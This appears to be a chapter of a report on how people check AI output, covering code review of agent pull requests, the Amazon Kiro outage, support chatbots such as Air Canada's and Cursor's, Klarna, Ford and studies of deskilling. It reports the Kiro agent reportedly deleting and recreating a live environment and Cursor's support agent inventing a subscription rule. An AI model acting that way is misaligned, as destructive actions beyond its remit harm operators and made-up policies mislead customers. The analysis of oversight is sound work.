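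Watanabe and colleagues, cited in a Carnegie Mellon study of the coding tool Cursor, found a much higher acceptance rate in ordinary use. Maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code. Those people could choose which changes to submit and improve them first, and maintainers could ask for revisions. A merged change may still contain errors that the maintainer missed. Together, the two results suggest that people do much of the work of making generated code acceptable between the agent's first attempt and the merge. If they stop doing that work, the acceptance rate in ordinary use is no longer a guide to the code's quality.

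Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives newer models a harder version of this task. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the problems, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the agent has to work out some requirements from the existing code. For instance, the request may describe a bug in one place when related code has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the grading criteria in the original version included correctness, test quality, style and whether the agent kept to the scope of the request.

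When Cognition launched the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. No other model in the published comparison reached 30%. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 the following month.

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is an average mark, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a mark based on a weighted list of criteria. Because no solution can get more than full marks, at least 45.5% of solutions must have met every essential requirement. That share could be considerably higher. If 60% met them and averaged about three-quarters of the marks, the score would be about the same.

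Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products. But the benchmark doesn't obviously favor the company, since its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%. METR's independent study supports the broader point that code can pass tests without being fit to merge.

FrontierCode also illustrates that human review is imperfect. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle edge cases in those original changes. One automated check found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. People had presumably reviewed at least some of that code before merging it.

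### More code for the same reviewers

When agents produce more pull requests and the reviewers' hours stay the same, reviewers have less time for each one, like the refund clerk whose requests doubled. Reviews might then get worse even if the new code is just as good as the old.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra code an agent can add. The study compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most of the adopters started using it between August 2024 and March 2025. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for trends that affected both groups.

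Lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, software that checks code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity, a measure of how tangled the code is, rose by 42%.

Much of this was the result of having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the size and pace of each project, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Many warnings are also harmless. The study therefore shows that the projects had more code to check and that some of it was harder to follow, but not that each line of generated code was more likely to contain a fault than a line written by a person. The researchers also found that complexity and warnings slowed later development, which may be one reason the early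 gain faded. Another is that some developers probably stopped using the tool.

The study did not measure review itself, and its median project had only three contributors. Figures on review time come mostly from companies with something to sell. One widely quoted figure, which Shen and colleagues repeat, is that the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. It comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and drew on data from more than 10,000 developers. Shen and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check code.

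The 91% increase is also hard to interpret. Software can record when a pull request was opened and when someone approved it, but it can't easily separate time spent reading from time spent waiting in a queue. The increase could mean that reviewers were reading more carefully, which would be good news, or that they had too many pull requests to get to, which would be bad.

Faros AI reported in 2026 that merges without any review had risen by 31%. This figure is more direct evidence of missing checks, but it has the same commercial origin and means little without the starting point. Many teams deliberately skip review for trivial changes such as spelling corrections, and a rise in those would matter much less than a rise in unreviewed changes to a payment system.

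There is less independent evidence on review load. Shen and colleagues cite a study of agent-written pull requests that found a growing gap between how fast people submit them and how fast others can review them. In one project, a developer submitted as many in three days with an agent as in the previous three years without one. That case is extreme, but it shows how one enthusiastic contributor can use up the time of all of a project's reviewers.

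Suppose that between 6% and 19% of changes that pass the tests are wrong, and that reviewers catch 39% of those, the share of silent defects that people fixed in the earlier experiment on supervising a coding agent. The rate of escaped errors, p(1 − d), would then be about 4% to 12% of these changes, compared with 6% to 19% without review. The two inputs come from very different settings, so the result is an illustration and not an estimate for any real company, but it shows that even a mediocre review can stop many errors.

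### The outages at Amazon

Companies rarely publish enough about an outage for outsiders to tell whether AI caused it. Two incidents at Amazon drew unusual attention because the Financial Times reported on them using internal sources and Amazon publicly disputed the reports.

The first was an interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, that involved Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. The second was a series of problems at Amazon's online shop, including an outage of about six hours in March 2026 that Amazon attributed to a faulty software deployment.

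| Point at issue | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in December | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. | A user's access controls were wrongly configured. The same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. |
| How far the problem extended | Employees described at least two recent disruptions involving AI tools. | The interruption affected one service in one region. The claim that a second event affected AWS was false. |
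| AI's part in the shop's problems | An internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a trend of incidents. | Only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. | The company had not introduced such a requirement. |

The accounts of the December interruption can be partly reconciled. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence. An agent can delete a live environment only if someone has given it permission, so the agent's decision and the faulty permissions could both have been necessary for the interruption. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer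 review for access to live systems.

The dispute over senior sign-off is harder to resolve from outside. The newspaper attributed the requirement to Dave Treadwell, a senior executive responsible for the shop's technology, but Amazon denied that any such requirement existed. Business Insider reported, also from internal documents, that Amazon was temporarily requiring two people to review changes to several hundred of its most important retail systems. Such a rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI. It could explain why staff expected stricter approval while Amazon denied having a special rule for AI, but nobody has confirmed this.

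It is reasonably well established that Kiro was involved in the December interruption and that a software deployment brought down the shop in March. There is no public evidence that AI-written code caused the March outage, although people often cite it as an example.

Amazon acknowledged a role for AI in only one retail incident, in which it said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an out-of-date internal wiki. If that account is right, this was a commission error, and a rule requiring senior engineers to review AI-written code would not have covered it because the AI had not written any code.

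## Customer service and quality inspection with fewer people

Customers notice at once when a faulty deployment takes down an online shop, as one did at Amazon in March 2026, but a support chatbot's wrong answer about a returns deadline is harder to spot. No test fails, and the customer has no copy of the real rules to compare the answer with. A wrongly refused return looks to the customer like a harsh policy. They may complain and shop elsewhere, and the shop never learns that its chatbot made the rule up.

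A chatbot that gets the rule wrong can also give every customer the same wrong deadline, so there may be no conflicting answer to reveal the mistake. When a clerk misremembers the deadline, some customers get the right date from another clerk, and eventually somebody notices the difference.

### A refund rule the airline didn't have

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents one such error. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the refund on 17 November.

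The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the first day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The call did not correct the chatbot's error, and there is no evidence that the two discussed claiming the reduced fare afterwards.

On 8 February 2023, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". This was 89 days after the conversation and three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of it. An employee added that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Nobody has published how many other customers got the same answer in those three months, or how many accepted the refusal because they hadn't kept a screenshot.

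The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Rivers also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. A sum that small gives a large airline little reason to pay someone to read its chatbot's replies, although the publicity probably cost it more.

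There is poor evidence that a language model invented the policy in this case, though people often cite it as an example. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The conversation also took place before the release of ChatGPT, which came out later that month. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script. The case is good evidence of how long a wrong answer can last in customer service, but it isn't evidence of how often language models produce one.

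*Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (Edwards, 2025, Ars Technica) describes an error at Cursor, the company behind the AI code editor. In April 2025, a fault was logging people out when they switched between computers. When a user asked about it, the company's AI support agent, "Sam", replied by email that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Users complained on public forums, some announced that they were cancelling, and a co-founder apologised.

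Cursor learned of its error far sooner than Air Canada did, mostly because of its customers. They were programmers who used several machines every day, so the rule seemed absurd to them, and they discussed it in public. Few people buy bereavement fares often enough to suspect a wrong answer about them. Most companies' customers are probably more like Air Canada's.

### Counting the customers who gave up

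Companies often judge a support chatbot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person. The rate is easy to measure and closely related to cost, because clerks don't have to handle contained contacts. But it counts customers who give up as contained, along with those who get the right answer.

Suppose the shop gets 1,000 contacts a month, and its chatbot passes customers to the clerk whenever they ask. The shop then makes the chatbot try three more times before it offers to pass them to the clerk. Some customers get their answer on the second or third try, but more of them leave. These numbers are invented.

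| | Easy to reach the clerk | Hard to reach the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contacts that reach the clerk | 400 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 80% |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 540 | 620 |
| Problems the clerk solves | 380 | 190 |
| Problems nobody solves | 80 | 190 |

Containment has risen by 20 percentage points and the clerk's workload has halved, but the number of customers left with an unsolved problem has more than doubled. If the shop counts every contained contact as resolved, its reports will show resolved cases rising from 980 to 990, when the true number has fallen from 920 to 810.

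Customers who try again can push the containment rate up further. If 100 of those who gave up start a new chat the next day and give up again, the shop has contained 900 of 1,100 contacts, or 82%. Asking customers whether the chatbot solved their problem would reveal some of these failures, but Moffatt would have answered yes on the day of the chat. To find that kind of error, somebody has to compare a sample of contained conversations with the actual rules.

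A high containment rate can still reflect a good service. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, reports that IBM's internal assistant for personnel questions answers 94% of them without involving a person. Employees asking about their holiday allowance probably prefer an instant answer, and they can easily complain if it's wrong. But the 94% includes any wrong answers, so the share answered correctly could be lower. Illingworth also groups IBM with companies that reversed course, because it plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. That plan covers many kinds of job, so it is weak evidence that the assistant fell short.

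According to Illingworth, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 and said that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. At the time, the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It later restored the jobs and admitted that its assessment had been flawed.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 people, or nine per working day. Even if the drop was real, it would have freed far fewer than 45 people unless the calls were very long or the staff had a lot of other work. The bank seems to have misjudged its workload. The reversal doesn't show whether the bot gave callers wrong answers.

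### What happened at Klarna

Both sides of the argument about AI in customer service cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Its 2024 claims about its AI assistant appear in *Klarna*, a customer story published by OpenAI, which supplied the model. Klarna claimed that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

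The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may well come back. But repeat inquiries could also fall because customers gave up on getting help. The other comparisons are less informative, since an assistant usually handles the simple requests and staff handle the ones it can't. Simple requests take less time and leave customers happier, whoever answers them.

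In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality". The Star reprinted the interview as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). A spokesperson told CX Dive that customers should always be able to speak to a human. Many people took this as an admission that the AI had failed.

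Klarna's actual change was smaller. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was hiring freelance agents for its outsourced customer service but was otherwise still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski told OODA Loop that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that had once taken about 800 people. CXM (2025) reported that by November 2025 the company had raised its estimate to 853 full-time agents and put the savings at about $60 million. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that in early 2026 the AI was still doing the work of more than 850 agents, and that Klarna was presenting human support as "VIP treatment", with flexible staffing that could grow when demand rose.

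Klarna can't have calculated all its estimates in the same way, so the rise from 700 to 853 doesn't show how much the assistant's work grew. In 2024, Klarna counted 2.3 million conversations a month as the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations each. A year later, it counted 1.3 million errands as the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 errands each. An errand may take several conversations, which could explain the difference.

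So Klarna added people but kept the AI, and it is wrong to cite it as a company that went back to human service. Its experience is also weak evidence that the AI works well, because Klarna has published how much the assistant handles and how much it saves, but not how often its answers are wrong. Siemiatkowski also didn't explain "lower quality", which could have meant wrong answers or that customers with complicated problems couldn't reach anyone.

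### Ford's engineers and Ford's cameras

In June 2026, Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, told reporters that the company had mistakenly believed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Over three years, the company had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees, to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools, according to *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by SupplyChainBrain.

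Within days this had become a story about AI taking engineers' jobs. Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* made that claim in its headline, and Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* referred to "AI layoffs". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also said Ford had replaced experienced engineers with AI. Illingworth went further and wrote that Ford had let its veteran inspectors go and then rehired 350 of them.

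In their quoted remarks, neither Poon nor Galhotra said that Ford had dismissed anyone because AI could do their job. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality wrong* (2026) summarised Poon as saying that Ford mistakenly believed AI could replace experienced workers, but Ford could have believed that without dismissing anyone because of it. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reported that many experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge. AI may have played some part in those departures, but the executives' quoted remarks don't show that it did.

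Ford's wording also changed. Galhotra had said "we brought back technical specialists", but the company later told the car website Motor1 that it had added the 350 "through internal promotions or new talent", which doesn't mention rehiring. Rosenholtz changed the headline and text of the Motor1 story, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, after getting that statement. It is therefore unclear how many of the 350 were former Ford employees.

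Ford put more people into checking designs and kept using AI to check assembly. The veteran engineers run compulsory weekly reviews of designs before they reach a factory, looking for parts that are likely to fail. The cameras inspect cars on the assembly line. One system uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections, and alerts an operator, who can fix a fault before the part moves on. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this system is running in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras.

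Each year the research firm JD Power asks American buyers about problems in their first 90 days with a new car. In the 2026 survey, Ford rose from tenth to first among mass-market brands. The table combines JD Power's (2026) figures with the 41-point improvement that Ford (2026) announced.

| Problems per 100 vehicles | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | −41 |
| Whole industry | 192 | 175 | −17 |

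Ford started out about average and improved by 24 points more than the industry. That is a large gain, but the survey counts many things that no inspector would call a defect. For example, better cupholders contributed more to the industry's improvement than any other single factor.

Experienced engineers are only one of Ford's explanations for the improvement. The company merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams in 2023, and it has replaced about two-thirds of their senior leaders and brought suppliers into the design process earlier. Ford attributes its largest gain, in infotainment, to better software, and it now runs new code through hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios before installing it in a car. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from more automated checking.

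Ford's recall record is less flattering. The company set the record for the most recalls in a single year in 2025 and was still the most recalled carmaker in America when it topped the survey. Rosenholtz reported that it was on course for fewer recalls in 2026 but might recall more vehicles. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair because a recall may involve a car designed years ago. The 2025 record is therefore poor evidence that AI inspection failed.

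The executives' account is still worth taking seriously, since companies seldom volunteer that they misjudged a technology. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that quality tools built on written requirements missed things that experienced engineers knew. Ford has not published how many faults the tools and the engineers each caught in the same designs, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the 350 people contributed.

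### How common the reversals are

Cases like these are now known as the "AI boomerang". Bussewitz (2026) writes in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …* that it's hard to know how common they are. Companies that cut support staff without trouble don't make the news, so the published cases could overstate the true rate. But Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that develops employment tests, suggested to Bussewitz that companies have good reason to rehire quietly after telling shareholders about the savings, so the published cases could also understate it.

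Most surveys come from firms with something to sell, which makes them less useful as evidence. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that about 29% of companies in a Robert Half survey had rehired people for the same roles they had eliminated. Robert Half is a staffing agency, so it earns money when companies hire. Illingworth gives the figure as 32% of American hiring managers, but TechSpot reports 32% for technology companies alone. Neither account makes clear whether the percentage covers all companies surveyed or only those that had cut jobs because of AI. A company might also refill a role because business picked up.

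Illingworth also cites a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In it, 39% of business leaders reported cutting jobs because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of all those surveyed, admitted they had made wrong decisions about the cuts. They may have meant that they dismissed the wrong people or handled the process badly, not that the AI couldn't do the work.

Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Gartner predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service jobs would refill them under new titles by 2027. These predictions are the two figures of about half in TechSpot's article, but according to its subheading, studies found that up to 50% of companies that replaced workers with AI are rehiring or regretting it.

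Gartner's survey of 321 customer service leaders is more informative than its forecast. Only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI. If the forecast is right and the survey is representative, about one in ten customer service departments will have cut staff and rehired, another one in ten will have cut staff and managed without them, and the other eight will never have cut anyone.

The managers' reasons are more relevant to checking. TechSpot reports that 38% of 2,000 hiring managers said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. That fits the cases above, in which companies could easily count what the AI handled but not the mistakes their staff had been catching. However, a staffing agency would have a commercial reason to publicise this answer.

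### Measuring results across many cases

Better evidence comes from research that compares results across many cases, including the ones that went well. The best-known study of customer service is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They followed 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

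With AI suggestions, less experienced and less skilled customer service agents became faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. An average suggestion helps an expert less, and accepting it can make the expert's work worse.

The 15% doesn't support letting AI answer customers alone, though managers sometimes cite it for that, because every suggestion in the study passed through a person who could reject it. The study also used an early assistant, so it is a poor guide to how well current models would do without that person. It does suggest that the refund shop could have the clerk write replies with the model's help instead of approving finished drafts.

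When nobody checks an AI's replies before they reach people, the catch rate is zero, so the escaped error rate equals the AI's error rate. An audit can estimate that rate, but whether it is acceptable depends partly on how often people would get the same questions wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the shop's chatbot replies are wrong. If clerks would get 2% wrong, leaving customers to the chatbot more than doubles the number of wrong answers. If clerks would also get 5% wrong and keep callers waiting half an hour, the chatbot is an improvement. OpenAI wrote that Klarna's assistant resolved errands more accurately than human agents, but the only figure it gave in support was the fall in repeat inquiries.

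## How people lose the skill to step in

A company that stops checking its AI's output may lose the ability to check it well. If an audit finds too many wrong replies, the refund shop can tell the clerk to go back to reading every draft, but the clerk may no longer be able to recognise the mistakes, however carefully they read.

Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued. A clerk who hasn't decided a claim for a year may forget that the returns period runs from delivery, not purchase. A clerk who joined after the chatbot took over may never have learned it. Even a clerk who knows every rule may not know what is happening now, such as that the supplier recalled one model of kettle on Monday. Human-factors researchers call knowledge of the current situation "situation awareness".

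Checkers who forget a rule, or never learn it, are worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, an ability measured by d′. Suppose an experienced clerk catches 80% of wrong drafts and rejects 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. If lack of practice lowers this to 1.5 and the clerk still rejects only 10% of correct drafts, the catch rate falls to 59%. If 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong, about four of them then reach customers instead of two. The clerk could catch 80% again by being stricter, but would then reject 26% of correct drafts.

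Missing a piece of news affects fewer replies, but it does more damage to those it affects. A clerk who hasn't heard about the recall has no reason to suspect a draft that ignores it. For errors that depend on the recall, the clerk's d′ is close to zero, even if they are excellent at spotting other errors.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared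 these with colonoscopies the same doctors had done in the three months before the software arrived.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them.

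The patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but their age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older.

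With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a smaller share than before they had the software, although randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. These figures fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the decline in unassisted detection had nothing to do with skill. Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software do worse without it, so trials comparing assisted and unassisted work may overstate its benefit.

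The decline was largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate, so the drop there may just have been the end of an unusually good run. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. They may still have known how to find adenomas but looked less carefully because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it should wear off faster.

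### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial gives some support to the idea that the effect wears off. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

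| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the Polish researchers, suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI.

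But the Norwegian study could have missed a similar decline. It didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and the growths doctors missed in Poland seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. AI also didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so those doctors may never have come to rely on it.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Its doctors therefore worked both with and without AI during the same period, as the Polish doctors had. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study covered 53 endoscopists and was not randomised. The doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

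*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent. Experienced doctors who do some of their work without AI therefore seem unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill. These studies are weaker evidence about people who stop doing the work altogether, because the doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves when the software was on, whereas the refund clerk no longer decides any claims.

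### Programmers who never learned

Newcomers have no old skill to fall back on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

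The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill of finding and explaining faults in code, which programmers need when they review an agent's work.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more partly because they ran into more errors. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to correct the misunderstanding before they could continue.

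The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
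| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI. Spending longer on the task didn't guarantee learning, since the slowest group had the lowest scores. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it didn't help either.

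The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. More curious programmers may have asked more questions and also learned more. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion some readers drew and Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation*. The AI group wasn't slower, and the trial covered one library, Trio, in a session of about an hour. The researchers paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as possible, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for their job. But the random assignment makes the trial good evidence that people can learn less from a task when an assistant is there to do it for them. Anthropic, which publicised the result, sells a coding agent, so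 commercial bias is unlikely to explain it.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it, although the study covered only six endoscopists. The difference may lie in how much of the work the AI takes over. Software that marks growths shows trainees ones they would have missed, but they still have to steer the camera and judge what each mark shows. A programmer whose chatbot writes the whole program has much less to practise, and a clerk who approves finished drafts is closer to that position than to the trainee's.

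Approving drafts may also teach people little about which decisions turn out badly. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety engineers develop judgement by predicting what will go wrong and then seeing what does. The paper is theoretical, but its argument would also apply to the shop. A clerk who decides a claim can compare what they expected with what the customer later tells them, while a clerk who only approved a draft may never have formed an expectation. A firm can bring in experienced people to teach newcomers, as Ford did with its veteran engineers, but only while such people are still available.

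### Losing track of the present state

A programmer whose AI agent has rewritten half of a program in a month may know Python as well as ever but no longer know where the program stores its passwords. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues make the same distinction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where an industrial operator can know how much it matters whether a valve is open without knowing whether it is open now.

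In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages or did more within a stage. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse, and they knew less about what was going on. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

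More automation tended to go with better performance in routine operation but worse performance when people had to take over after a failure. The average correlations were 0.51 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. They are based on rankings, so they show how consistently performance rose or fell but not by how much. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a failure. The harm seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action, as when the shop's model goes from looking up the delivery date to drafting the refusal.

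Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tried to fill that gap by testing expert operators in a nuclear plant simulator. They carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, which would make simple experiments a poor way to predict what happens in a control room.

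Wickens and colleagues objected that the computer support in this study never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and operators with more support might be expected to deal with that at least as well. The study also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Its measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms and kept to their sceptical conclusion.

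The objection about the valve greatly weakens the study as evidence about checking AI, because a checker has to cope when the AI itself is wrong. But evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues describe the question as open. Teaching slides from NASA, by contrast, present the trade-off as a general rule, though they add that a more transparent system can reduce the problems.

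### Whether anyone will need the lost skill

One view is that a lost skill matters only if someone will have to use it again. Few people worry that they can no longer do long division, because they don't expect to need it. The skill to step in may also become unnecessary if models learn to handle the exceptions that now go to people.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the Polish study it responds to, calls the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who spend less effort searching every frame might take more care to examine the whole bowel or to decide which growths matter, but the Polish study didn't measure this. Van de Sande and colleagues think the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading.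 In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their work as generating hypotheses and cited evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

The letter compares AI with calculators and autopilot, which are very different. People using a calculator almost never have to finish a sum by hand, but an autopilot can disconnect in flight, so pilots still have to know how to fly.

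The harm from a lost skill depends on how often the model is wrong. When 10 drafts in 100 were wrong, the out-of-practice clerk missed about two more errors per 100 replies. If the model gets only 1 draft in 200 wrong, the same loss of skill means about one more missed error per 1,000 replies. A shop could reasonably accept that for ordinary refunds.

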